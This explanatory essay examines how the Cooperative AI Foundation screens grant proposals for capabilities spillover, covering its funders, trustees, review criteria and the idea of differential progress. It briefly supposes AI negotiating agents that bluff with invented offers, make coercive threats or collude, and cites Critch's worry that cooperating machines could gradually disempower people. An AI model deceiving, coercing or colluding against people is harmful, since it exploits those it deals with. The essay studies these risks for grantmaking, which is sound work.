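# How cooperative AI funders screen grant proposals for capabilities spillover

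## Cooperative AI, its funders and the meaning of capabilities spillover

Cooperative AI is research on AI systems that help agents with differing goals, human or artificial, reach jointly better outcomes. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), the charity that specialises in funding this research, has made grants since 2021. Many of the skills the field studies are as useful for cheating a partner as for reaching a fair deal, and some could make AI systems better at almost everything. CAIF and other philanthropies that fund AI safety therefore need a way to identify proposals that would improve cooperation without also making AI systems better at cheating or more capable in general.

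A grant proposal might aim to train a software agent to predict how a negotiating partner will respond to an offer. For example, the agent might be buying a machine part for a client who will pay up to £100, from a seller whose agent will accept £80 or more. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, and their joint gain is £20 whatever the price. If the buyer's agent cannot predict the seller's reactions, it may open so low that the seller walks away and that gain is lost. The researchers want it to predict well enough to open at a price that keeps the seller negotiating.

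But the same predictor can also be misused without retraining. Someone could use it to predict whether the seller would drop to £81 on hearing of a rival offer that does not exist, or whether a threat would work better. The training method may also have other uses. If the researchers discover that their agent predicts better when it keeps a running record of a long conversation, a developer could use the same technique in agents that write software and never negotiate with anyone.

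Capabilities spillover is an unwanted gain in what AI systems can do, produced by research funded for safety or cooperation. The invented rival offer is an example of dual-use spillover, a gain in a social skill that serves cooperation but also deception, manipulation or coercion. The record-keeping trick is an example of general-capability spillover, which makes AI systems better at tasks overall. To assess dual-use spillover, a reviewer has to ask who could use the skill and against whom. For general-capability spillover, the reviewer has to ask whether developers would adopt the method and whether they would soon have found it anyway. A reviewer who checks a proposal only for whether it teaches AI systems to deceive will miss the record-keeping trick.

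The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) describes both worries in its mission statement. Understanding other agents helps with both cooperation and manipulation, and an agent that can bind itself to a mutually beneficial agreement can also bind itself to a coercive threat. More general intelligence makes any gap between an AI system's goals and human goals more dangerous. CAIF therefore favours differential progress, which means advancing beneficial capabilities faster than harmful or dual-use ones.

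The negotiation proposal is invented, but it closely resembles a real grant. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists $450,000 for Natasha Jaques at the University of Washington and Sergey Levine at Berkeley to study cooperation and negotiation in large language models. They were to build a benchmark, or standard test, that measures negotiation, deception, modelling of other agents and moral reasoning in conversations with people. The foundation says the work could help defend against models capable of deception or coercion, and could lead to better algorithms for cooperating in conversation.

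### Capabilities, propensities and settings

The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF) 2025 call for proposals treats cooperative capabilities and propensities separately. A cooperative capability is what a system can do that bears on cooperation, and a cooperative propensity is what it tends to do when it could act otherwise. An agent's ability to predict is a capability, for example, while its tendency to use predictions to find a fair price or to time a bluff is a propensity. CAIF's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities (High Priority)* lists attachment to some idea of fairness, seeking influence over others, vengefulness and spite as examples of propensities. Some propensities can either help or harm cooperation, such as a readiness to punish, which can hold an agreement together or start a feud.

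CAIF wants agents to have propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when some of the other agents try to exploit them, which takes more than being nice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that always cooperates in this game is easy to exploit, and CAIF doubts that many people would deploy one.

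Research on propensities is only partly safe, even though it adds no new skill. CAIF also asks for work on how training produces such propensities, and knowing which training data make a model spiteful would let someone train a spiteful model on purpose.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) uses "cooperative capability" in its funding principle to mean one that raises social welfare in a wide range of environments, which is much narrower than any skill relevant to cooperation. The negotiation predictor is clearly relevant to cooperation, but whether it meets CAIF's definition depends on how people would use it, which nobody knows when the proposal arrives. CAIF's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities (High Priority)* warns applicants that many capabilities are dual-use and invites research into how far the beneficial ones can be developed separately. CAIF's screen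 therefore relies on a distinction that CAIF itself still treats as partly a research question.

In a fully cooperative setting, all the agents want the same outcome, like two robots carrying one table. With two agents, this means their payoffs are equal in every outcome, or $u_1 = u_2$. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller both want a deal, for example, but each pound off the price benefits the buyer and costs the seller. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) believes that the most important failures of cooperation happen between agents with different objectives, and it tells applicants in *Research Grants 2025* that fully cooperative work is much less likely to score highly on impact.

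CAIF most wants to fund research on agents whose interests diverge. That preference is sensible given its mission, but it makes dual-use spillover a concern. Two robots with identical goals have little reason to lie to each other, so the main worry about research on them is general-capability spillover.

### Who pays for CAIF and who runs it

The stated mission of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is to support research that makes advanced AI systems better at cooperating, in ways that benefit everyone. A commentary in *Nature* announced the foundation on 4 May 2021. The Center for Emerging Risk Research backed it with a $15 million commitment. In a statement on an early CAIF page, the center described itself as a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023), and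 is now Macroscopic Ventures.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) depends almost completely on Polaris. CAIF's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) puts that year's instalment from Polaris at £1,948,409, out of a total income of £1,970,726. No other large donor could have insisted on stricter or looser rules. Polaris also has a stake in the wider industry. Its past investments include the Series A and Series B funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026).

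People from AI companies have sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) from the start. The five founding trustees included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Amodei resigned on 1 March 2025, and Horvitz is no longer listed as a trustee. The five current trustees are Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who chairs the board; Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind; Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, which funds CAIF; and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. CAIF's advisors include Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, Noam Brown of OpenAI and Natasha Jaques, who holds posts at the University of Washington and Google DeepMind. Advisors may apply for grants, under conflict-of-interest rules.

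The people on this list who build frontier systems are probably better than most at spotting a capability advance in a modest-looking proposal, but they also work for companies that would profit from one. Nothing public suggests that an employer's interest has influenced a CAIF decision, though an outsider can't rule it out.

At the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), the size of a grant determines who makes the final decision. In 2023 the trustees decided on grants above £200,000, and the Executive Team, made up of the managing director and the research director, decided on the rest. CAIF's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) gives a threshold of £50,000. CAIF puts its median grant at close to £150,000, so the decision on a typical grant moved from the Executive Team to the trustees.

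CAIF has also changed who screens proposals before they reach that stage. In 2024 technical staff chose which proposals went to external reviewers, and a committee of advisors then made recommendations to the trustees. From the third round of that year the committee could also overrule early rejections. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, this left most of the power with outsiders who had other jobs, changed from round to round and were not directly accountable for the results. For 2025 CAIF gave its own staff responsibility for the final recommendations, though advisors still review the shortlist and can make their own recommendations. This is arguably better for judging spillover, because the same few people see every proposal and can remember their earlier decisions. It also makes the process depend heavily on a very small team, since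 CAIF averaged six employees in 2024 and had to hire contractors to get through the applications.

CAIF began to fund research jointly in June 2026, when it opened a call worth up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google.org (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). The call concerns multi-principal settings, in which different people or organisations deploy the agents that interact. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, is thus a partner in the call as well as the employer of two CAIF trustees.

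### Where a funder can screen

A funder has three chances to stop an unwanted project, and the negotiation proposal shows how they differ.

A funder can write the scope of its call to exclude certain projects. This takes little effort and treats everyone alike, and researchers can read the scope before they spend a month on a proposal. But it sorts proposals by topic, and spillover often depends on the method. CAIF's 2025 call accepts only work in listed research areas and generally excludes the problem of aligning one artificial agent with one human. The negotiation predictor would pass easily, because evaluating cooperation-relevant capabilities is one of CAIF's two high-priority areas.

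A funder can also use its application questions to make researchers explain what their results might enable and what they intend to do about it. Researchers are worth asking because they know their method better than any reviewer will, but they also want the money, so they may understate the risks. In the first stage of the 2025 process, applicants had two pages, plus a budget estimate and details about themselves, so any discussion of misuse left less room for the science. CAIF does give them a reason to discuss misuse, since it says it is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that distinguish desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones. An applicant could improve their chances by proposing to measure how often the agent's predictions lead to fair deals and how often they lead to successful bluffs.

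Last, the funder can instruct its reviewers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) *Assessment Criteria* lists impact, tractability, neglectedness, risk and cost-effectiveness. Under the risk criterion, reviewers consider whether a project might do harm, for instance by "contributing to development of more dangerous systems", and whether the applicants manage that risk properly. This is the only one of the three points at which someone other than the applicant assesses the particular project, including its method. It is also the hardest to observe from outside, because CAIF does not publish weights for the five criteria. A reader cannot tell whether a bad mark for risk is enough to reject a proposal or whether an excellent mark for impact can outweigh it.

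### What outsiders can see

The public record covers the rules more fully than the decisions. The calls, guidelines for applicants, review criteria and annual accounts are all public. CAIF also publishes a summary of each grant, usually a paragraph giving the recipient, the amount and the aim, though with some delay. In July 2025, four grants from that year had yet to appear (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). The summary of the Washington and Berkeley project is typical in that it gives reasons for doing the work but no information on how the reviewers rated its risk.

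CAIF keeps scores, reviews and rejected proposals private, which matters more because it rejects most applications. In 2024 it received a little more than 350 applications and funded three, for £657,000 in total. CAIF says a large majority of the applications were out of scope and many of the others did not fit its priorities. It has not said how many, if any, it rejected on grounds of risk. If the funded projects look harmless, the risk criterion may have worked, dangerous proposals may have failed for other reasons, or nobody may have submitted one.

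As of December 2024, every proposal CAIF had funded under the new programme had been subject to conditions or revisions. Some of those changes could have dealt with spillover, by narrowing an experiment or holding back a tool, but the published summaries would not show this. Applicants see little more than the public does. CAIF does not tell them who reviewed their work, and since 2025 it has not expected to give feedback to those it rejects at the first stage. A researcher whose negotiation proposal was rejected at that stage would probably never learn whether the reason was the risk, the scope or the budget.

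## How differential progress became a funding principle, 2020 to 2022

The worry that research on cooperation could make AI systems better at deceiving and coercing is older than CAIF. In September 2020 the organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published a statement of aims that included a sentence calling for research on exclusion, collusion and coercion as well as on the benefits of cooperation. Three months later, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) expanded that sentence into a full section. Five of the paper's eight authors later became trustees or advisors of CAIF.

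### The downsides in the founding paper

Successful cooperation by definition helps the agents who take part, but it can hurt everyone else. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of criminals, who can work together more easily because of cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on the dark web. Bidders in an auction can collude to fix prices, and some economists and lawyers think pricing software could raise the risk of collusion between firms that never communicate. Cartel members don't have to deceive or threaten each other, so a reviewer who looks only for deception and threats would miss this kind of harm.

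The paper also covers coercion, which means getting something from someone through threats or force. It lists understanding, commitment, communication and institutional design as skills that can help with coercion. An agent that learns to send messages others will believe can use that ability to lie, and knowing how to design a good institution helps someone who wants to manipulate one.

Cooperation also sometimes relies on coercion. A contract holds because each party accepts punishment for breaking it. Competition between groups has plausibly driven much of the growth of cooperation, in biology and in human history, and it's a good source of training tasks for AI agents. But if the best way to teach agents to cooperate is to make teams of them compete hard, they will probably learn to compete and coerce too. A funder can't avoid this by choosing harmless topics, because the unwanted skills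 come from the training method.

Dafoe and colleagues still think the research is worthwhile. They hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance, because the benefits to those who cooperate are direct, while the harms to outsiders are side effects, which they expect to be smaller in total. They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train hard stay about evenly matched. Even destructive abilities may cancel out through deterrence, as they say has happened with nuclear weapons. Historically, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones, from single cells joining into organisms to tribes joining into states.

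The cancelling argument matters most for a funder, but it only works if both sides improve. A company with a better negotiating agent may be dealing with customers who have no agent at all, and people don't get better at resisting manipulation just because someone has trained a better model. The nuclear example is weak too, because a single failure of deterrence could be catastrophic. The hypothesis is limited to broadly distributed gains, and the paper treats the strength of the argument as an open question. But a grantmaker has little control over distribution, because once a method is public, those who can adopt it fastest benefit first.

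The paper's discussion of downsides ends with the question of whether some skills favour cooperation over coercion. One candidate is skill at "cheap talk", meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, since an agent can ignore them if listening doesn't benefit it. Another is the ability to make commitments that need several parties, such as contracts, rather than commitments one party can make alone. In both cases the other side can refuse to take part, which makes these skills harder to use for coercion. The ability to refuse doesn't prevent collusion, because the members of a cartel all join willingly.

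### Critch's assessment of multi-agent research

A less hopeful assessment had appeared a month earlier, on 19 November 2020. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch rated ten areas of AI research by how much they might help to prevent human extinction or a comparable disaster. One was multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error while interacting with each other. It overlaps heavily with the technical side of cooperative AI. Critch gave it 2 out of 10, compared with 8 for interpretability research and 7 for computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can turn individual preferences into group decisions. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

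His main reason was that companies would probably use the research to deploy fleets of machines that interact quickly with each other and might endanger society. He thought the most useful projects were those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in a competitive environment, because this could prevent destructive conflicts. This is very close to the mixed-motive work CAIF prefers. But even this work could extend the exclusion problem to all of humanity. He warned that it could make it easier for machines to cooperate while excluding people, who might gradually lose their influence and finally be replaced.

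Part of this objection applies even to agents that never lie or make threats. If research makes fleets of agents work better, companies will deploy them sooner. Critch made the same complaint about research on aligning AI systems with their users, which he thought would speed up deployment and leave society less time to agree on rules. His worry is therefore closer to general-capability spillover than to dual-use spillover.

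He also scored each area for neglect, with a high score meaning that too few people work on it. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a 5 for 2015 and a 4 for 2020, and predicted a 0 by 2030. If that prediction is right, a charity that funds generic work in the area does little good or harm, because others will do it anyway. Critch gave the area 6 out of 10 for educational value, since researchers can learn from it how hard it is to get groups of agents to behave well. A project might therefore be worth funding for what it reveals about failures, even if nobody should use its methods.

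### The Clifton and Martin seminar

On 10 March 2022 Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued, at one of CAIF's own seminars, that the foundation should be selective about which skills it helps to advance. Clifton was then a research analyst at CAIF and a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he worked on possible causes of conflict involving AI systems. Martin was a PhD student whose independent research the center had supported. The abstract, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), sets out an argument with five steps:

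1. Skills that help an agent do well among other agents can reduce social welfare.
2. This applies even to skills that are central to cooperation, such as understanding others and making commitments.
3. CAIF's mission is to improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI systems for the benefit of all humanity.
4. CAIF should therefore focus on skills that robustly improve social welfare, and avoid those that are dangerously dual-use.
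5. To know whether this is working, researchers need to define and measure cooperative intelligence rigorously.

The premises about harm are hard to dispute, and they match what Dafoe and colleagues had written. But the conclusion that CAIF should focus on robustly beneficial skills also requires that such skills exist and that someone can identify them in advance. If every skill that helped with cooperation helped equally with coercion, the same argument would be a reason to fund nothing. Cheap talk and contracts suggest that some skills help more with cooperation than with coercion, although the founding paper describes them only as plausible candidates.

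The demand for measurement means that CAIF could find out it was wrong, which a general call for caution would not allow. A researcher might train an agent in some skill, place it among honest, selfish and exploitative partners in many games, and check whether the group as a whole does better than before the training.

This is hard to do well. The result depends on the choice of games, for example. If nine games out of ten reward trade and only one rewards threats, almost any social skill will look beneficial. The result also depends on what counts as welfare. Suppose a buyer's agent invents a rival offer to get a machine part for £81 instead of £90. The buyer gains £9 and the seller loses £9, so a measure that adds up everyone's gains would show no harm. To detect the harm, the measure would have to include who gets what, or the later deals that fail because sellers stop believing buyers.

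Clifton and Martin described their work on definition and measurement as early-stage. CAIF adopted their recommendation before anyone could reliably check whether a project met it.

### What CAIF's principle covers

The mission statement of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is undated but refers to the seminar as recent. In the statement, CAIF promises to support research that leads to "significant progress on cooperative capabilities", meaning those that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments. The progress should be significant "relative to progress on capabilities that are dual-use", such as those useful for deception, manipulation or disempowering other agents. CAIF reasons that dual-use capabilities may not robustly improve social welfare.

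This comparison covers only cooperative and dual-use capabilities. It leaves out general capability, although CAIF mentions just before it that more general intelligence makes misaligned goals more dangerous. The record-keeping trick from the negotiation proposal is hard to place in either group because it would also improve agents that write software. If it counted as dual-use because more capable systems are also better at lying, almost every advance in AI would be dual-use, and the principle would no longer help to choose between proposals.

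Other people were already using broader wording. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (June 2022) lists cooperative AI as an area of safety research and describes its aim of making AI agents better at positive-sum games as "subject to capabilities externalities constraints", meaning limits on the work's side effects on what AI systems can do. A reviewer who applied that condition would have to ask about the record-keeping trick.

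Collusion isn't among CAIF's examples of dual-use capabilities either, although it comes first in the founding paper's discussion of downsides. The principle can still cover collusion if "social welfare" includes people outside the cooperating group. CAIF probably intends this, since it describes the benefit of all as its fundamental concern.

The word "relative" also makes the principle fairly permissive. A project may advance a dual-use skill and still qualify if it advances cooperative skills sufficiently more, but CAIF doesn't say how much more is enough. The principle is a preference between projects and, unlike a scope exclusion, rules none out. CAIF admits on the same page that researchers still need to define cooperative intelligence fully.

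The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) asks one question about timing, under the heading of neglectedness, which is whether the work is likely to be done anyway. It prioritises improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would have been unlikely without its support. The question is meant to ensure that CAIF's money produces a benefit nobody else would have produced. The statement has no matching question about whether the harm would have happened anyway.

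### A worked example with invented numbers

The relative amounts of progress and the timing both matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a project publishes a method for training negotiating agents, and firms use these agents in 1,000 negotiations a year over the same kind of machine part as before, where each deal creates a joint gain of £20.

The method raises the share of negotiations that end in a deal from 50% to 80%. But it also makes the agents better at threats, and the share of negotiations in which a threat does damage rises from 1% to 6%. Each damaging threat leaves the two sides a combined £150 worse off.

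The project makes the world £1,500 a year worse off, even though improving the beneficial skill by 30 percentage points and the harmful one by 5, a ratio of six to one, looks like excellent differential progress. The 300 extra deals are worth £6,000 a year, while the 50 extra damaging threats cost £7,500. Because one damaging threat costs as much as seven and a half deals are worth, the ratio would have to be 7.5 to one for the project to break even.

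So far this assumes that neither skill would have appeared without the project. If $t_B$ is the number of years by which the project brings the beneficial skill forward, and $t_H$ is the same for the harmful skill, then its net effect in pounds is

$$N = 6000\,t_B - 7500\,t_H.$$

The table counts effects over ten years, so neither $t_B$ nor $t_H$ can be more than ten.

| What would have happened without the project | Benefit | Harm | Net effect |
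|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill arrives within ten years | £60,000 | £75,000 | −£15,000 |
| Only the harmful skill arrives, after two years | £60,000 | £15,000 | +£45,000 |
| Both skills arrive after two years | £12,000 | £15,000 | −£3,000 |
| Only the beneficial skill arrives, after two years | £12,000 | £75,000 | −£63,000 |

The ratio is six to one in every row, but the net effect ranges from a gain of £45,000 to a loss of £63,000. If the beneficial skill would not have arrived within the ten years without the project, the project does more good than harm whenever the harmful skill would have arrived within eight years. If both skills would have arrived at the same time, the project always does net harm, though only a little if they would have arrived soon.

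A funder should care about the net difference a grant makes, and relative progress is only a rough guide to it. In defence of CAIF's principle, no reviewer can estimate with much confidence how much harm a future threat would do or when a skill will arrive, so a rough comparison may be the best available. The word "significant" also helps, because it excludes projects with a good ratio but hardly any benefit. Still, reviewers could ask how bad the harmful use would be and how soon it would come without the grant, and they would learn more from even vague answers than from comparing the two skills alone.

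### The general theory, and the problem of context

CAIF's principle is a version of an older idea, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development in 2002. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes it as influencing the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk. For instance, a government might delay a dangerous technology while speeding up a defence against it or a safer substitute. Allan Dafoe co-wrote this paper and was the lead author of the cooperative AI agenda.

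According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the approach is practical only when someone can anticipate a technology's effects and speed up or delay its arrival. They find that both are sometimes possible, and they don't offer the approach as a replacement for wider governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea but keeps both conditions.

Unlike this theory, CAIF's principle doesn't specify a particular risk or require the beneficial capability to protect anyone from the harmful one. The agents in the example got better at closing deals, which did nothing to protect sellers from threats. If the project had also given the sellers' agents a way to block half of the extra damaging threats, the harm would have fallen from £7,500 to £3,750 a year. The project would then have been worthwhile, with a net gain of £2,250 a year, even if neither skill would have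 been developed without it.

A deeper objection is that the value of a skill depends on who uses it and in what circumstances. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) gives examples of technologies that are hard to classify. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can serve as a weapon if its owner denies it to an enemy population. Nielsen notes that funders increasingly base decisions on differential development, and worries that poor definitions could make them create more problems than they solve. He recommends regular re-evaluation and independent judgements from people with different backgrounds.

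Experts can also misjudge a technology. Sandberg gives an example in *Differential Technology Development*. In the 1960s, the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to build a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of a technology, when progress is incremental or when the technology spreads slowly. He expects differential development to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are indirect and hard to foresee.

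By these standards, some cooperative AI skills are much easier to judge than others. If a device lets an agent commit irrevocably to a threat, the danger is obvious from the design. A tool that predicts other agents' behaviour is harder to judge because it is general-purpose, and its effects depend almost completely on its users.

This is compatible with CAIF's principle, which calls for capabilities that raise welfare in a wide range of environments, so a skill can qualify even if it does harm in a few. But this dependence on context makes the principle much harder to apply to a proposal. Nobody has built the system yet, let alone tested it in many environments, so reviewers mostly have to guess.

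It may help funders to consider an agent's character as well as its skills. A commenter on an EA Forum post about cooperative AI suggested that the AI system best at building trust probably couldn't also be the best at lying, much as a character in a role-playing game has a limited number of points to divide among traits. If so, funders could support traits that make an agent trustworthy without improving its ability to deceive. This is only a conjecture, and con artists are some evidence against it, since good ones are often very good at building trust.

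### Would the skills arrive anyway?

The post *Cooperative AI*, subtitled "Three things that confused me as a beginner", gives a common reply to worries about dual-use spillover. Its author, a CAIF employee, recalls reading a list of the skills that the field studies and thinking that it sounded dangerous. The author still considers the skills potentially dangerous, but argues that people outside cooperative AI are developing them, so the field should mainly study them as they emerge and help the beneficial uses get ahead. The author also calls for extreme caution.

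A commenter on the post pointed out that the author's employer has an interest in this conclusion, and wanted to read more about how people in the field deal with dual-use risks in practice. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and it is convincing for some skills. Companies have obvious commercial reasons to build systems that predict what people want and communicate persuasively, with or without a charity's support. Critch's prediction that multi-agent reinforcement learning would not be neglected at all by 2030 also supports the argument.

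A more general version of the argument comes from Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology makes possible, unless research more or less stops. Sandberg takes the conjecture seriously but points out that the order in which technologies arrive can still make a great difference. For example, he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. So even if every dangerous social skill will exist one day, it matters whether a grant brings one forward by six months or by eight years.

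The reply also applies to benefits. If other people will soon develop an agent that understands its negotiating partners, they will soon develop most of its good uses too, so the grant does little good or harm. The reply justifies a grant only if others will soon develop the harmful skill anyway but not the beneficial one. This is the case in the second row of the table, the only row in which the hypothetical project does more good than harm.

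CAIF's interest in neglected work makes this harder. The projects that look most neglected are those nobody else would do soon, so reviewers can't easily excuse their harmful side effects by saying someone else would have caused them. One example might be a new way for AI agents to make binding commitments to each other. If no company is working on it, CAIF's money could make a real difference to whether agents can keep their promises. It could make just as much difference to whether they can make credible threats, unless the researchers find a design that works only when both sides agree to it.

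The reply is more convincing as a defence of research on skills that other people have already built into agents. Measuring how often existing negotiation agents bluff adds little to their ability to bluff, and the results could help people defend themselves. But developers can train a new agent to score well on a published test, so reviewers would still need to ask what the test rewards.

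## Risk as one of five review criteria in the open call, 2023 to 2024

Once many proposals began to arrive, the Cooperative AI Foundation's reviewers needed a more practical test than the differential progress principle. The foundation completely revised its grant process in 2023 and issued the first call under the new system at the end of the year. DevelopmentAid's *Call for Proposals* (2023) lists the posting date as 8 December. In its 2023 accounts, the foundation said it planned four rounds a year, to coincide with board meetings, and expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024 if it received enough good proposals.

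According to ICTworks' *Artificial Intelligence Research Grants*, a project had to address a multi-agent or cooperation problem involving AI, produce results potentially relevant to the most advanced AI systems, and make a major contribution to AI development that benefits society to be in scope. A project could meet all these conditions and still do harm as a side effect, so the reviewers had to look for such harm.

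### The five criteria

The Cooperative AI Foundation describes five criteria as central to its evaluation of every proposal:

- Impact: how important the results would be for society if the project succeeded, and whether it could be among the most important current work in cooperative AI.
- Tractability: whether the problem is solvable in general, and whether this team can do the work.
- Neglectedness: how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon without the grant.
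- Risk: whether the project "might have harmful consequences, such as contributing to development of more dangerous systems", and whether the applicants manage such risks appropriately.
- Cost-effectiveness: whether the budget suits the work and keeps overheads to a minimum.

This wording comes from an undated page that must be later than the 2024 rounds, because it mentions a track for early-career researchers that CAIF introduced for 2025. Reviewers in 2024 may have used a slightly different version.

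Impact, tractability and neglectedness are common criteria in philanthropy. On its general mission page, the Cooperative AI Foundation says that importance, neglectedness and tractability guide its choices, and it discusses differential progress separately. The risk criterion gives reviewers a place to record concerns about spillover, which don't obviously fit under any of those three.

The risk criterion is also broader than the differential progress principle, which leaves out general capability. A system can become more dangerous just by becoming more capable, so a reviewer could mark the negotiation proposal down for its record-keeping trick, even though the trick has nothing to do with deception. "Harmful consequences" could also include collusion that hurts outsiders, or harm to volunteers who talk to a manipulative agent during an experiment.

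But the risk question is vague, because CAIF doesn't say what the systems would have to be more dangerous than. If the comparison is with today's systems, almost any project that improves an agent's social skills carries some risk. If it is with the systems that would exist without the project, the reviewer has to guess how soon someone else would develop the same method. Two careful reviewers could disagree about a proposal because they read the question differently.

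The part about managing risks allows a dangerous project to pass if the precautions are good enough. For example, the negotiation researchers could offer to publish their test results but not the trained predictor. That would make it harder for a fraudster to use the predictor, but it wouldn't stop an AI developer from reading about the record-keeping trick and copying it. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the precaution fits the type of spillover.

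CAIF does not publish weights for the criteria or a pass mark, and either could change a decision. Suppose reviewers score each criterion out of 5, with 5 for risk going to the safest projects. The negotiation proposal gets 5 for impact, 5 for tractability, 4 for neglectedness, 1 for risk and 4 for cost-effectiveness, an average of 3.8. A safer proposal gets 3, 3, 3, 5 and 4, an average of 3.6. The negotiation proposal wins if only the average counts, but fails if CAIF also requires at least 2 for risk.

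### Neglectedness as an indirect screen

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) warns applicants that proposals with significant potential commercial value are less likely to score well on neglectedness. In its 2025 call, CAIF explains that it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, because such research can typically attract other money and CAIF wants to use its funds cost-effectively.

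The neglectedness criterion probably also works as a safety measure, although CAIF doesn't present it as one. AI developers mostly adopt a new method because it makes their products better or cheaper. A proposal to halve the cost of running language-model agents would be a clear case of general-capability spillover. It would also interest all AI developers, so it would score badly on neglectedness, and CAIF would probably reject it even if no reviewer had thought about the risk.

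This only works if the commercial value is visible in the proposal. The negotiation researchers aren't trying to sell anything or to improve agents that write software, and they might discover the record-keeping trick a year after CAIF approved the grant. A method can also spread even if nobody makes money from it at first, because academics publish their methods and share their code, and their students take what they learned to jobs at AI companies.

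Neglectedness is even less useful for screening out dual-use spillover. A fraudster or a secret police force might want a persuasive agent that no respectable company would sell. A device that lets an agent commit irrevocably to a threat might have no legal market, so research on it would look very neglected.

The criterion may also exclude work that would protect people. A tool that warns shoppers when a sales agent is bluffing could be a good business, so CAIF might leave it to investors. That is reasonable if investors fund it, but they may prefer to fund the company that makes the sales agent.

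### The route of a proposal in 2024

In 2024, every applicant submitted a full proposal by one of four deadlines between January and October. The Cooperative AI Foundation described what happened next in a post of 6 December 2024. The negotiation proposal can illustrate at what point in this process someone might have noticed its risks.

The proposal would probably have passed the initial screening, because negotiation between agents with different interests is clearly part of cooperative AI. At the internal review, CAIF's staff or contractors might have recognised that the predictor could help a buyer bluff. They would have had to read the method closely to notice that the record-keeping trick would be useful outside negotiation.

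CAIF's policy was to keep a proposal in the process if there was any doubt about whether to reject it. So an internal reviewer with a vague worry about the method would probably have passed the proposal on to people who knew more. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain risk, provided that the reviewer also passes on the worry. Otherwise, the next reader may assume that the internal reviewers found nothing wrong.

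External reviewers were the most likely to understand a proposal's method. CAIF relied on senior researchers, most of whom volunteered their time. But a reviewer who reads only a few proposals can't easily tell whether a risk is unusual for the field, and may be so used to a technique that they no longer notice its dangers.

The grantmaking committee then made its recommendations. From the third round, an extra committee stage let it overrule the internal reviewers, so in principle it could block a worrying proposal as well as save a good one. Each committee stage added about a week. When advisors were unavailable, CAIF sometimes asked other senior researchers to fill in, so different people could assess similar proposals in the January and October rounds.

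The trustees, who made the final decision on larger grants, were well placed to ask whether a project fitted CAIF's mission, but were less likely to find a methodological problem that several specialists had missed.

CAIF mentions no separate risk review in its account of these steps, and no person with special responsibility for risk. Several readers had a chance to spot a danger, but each could assume that somebody else had checked. A simple remedy would be to have the internal reviewer write a short note on possible misuse and on who might adopt the method, and to require each later reader to agree or disagree with it.

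### Three grants and half a budget

The four rounds led to only three grants. CAIF had asked for revisions to two more proposals, worth about £170,000. Fewer than one application in a hundred had succeeded by the end of the year, and CAIF had spent less than half its grant budget.

In the December post, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) blamed itself for failing to explain its scope and priorities and for attracting too few good proposals. It also described problems with how it made decisions and how much senior staff time the process took. It added that proposals lacking technical detail could be rejected at internal review. In its 2025 call, CAIF says it regularly rejects proposals that cost too much for their expected impact.

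CAIF's post doesn't include spillover or any other harm among the reasons for rejection or the difficulties. This is only weak evidence that the risk criterion decided few cases, because CAIF wrote the post to explain changes to the programme and had little reason to discuss a criterion that was causing no trouble.

Most applications probably also failed for other reasons before their risk could matter. Suppose that 75% of the 350 were out of scope and that half of the rest didn't fit CAIF's priorities. That would leave about 44 proposals. These percentages are invented, but they fit CAIF's general description of the applications. If reviewers had rejected four of the 44 as too dangerous, CAIF could easily have left this out of a general account of its first year.

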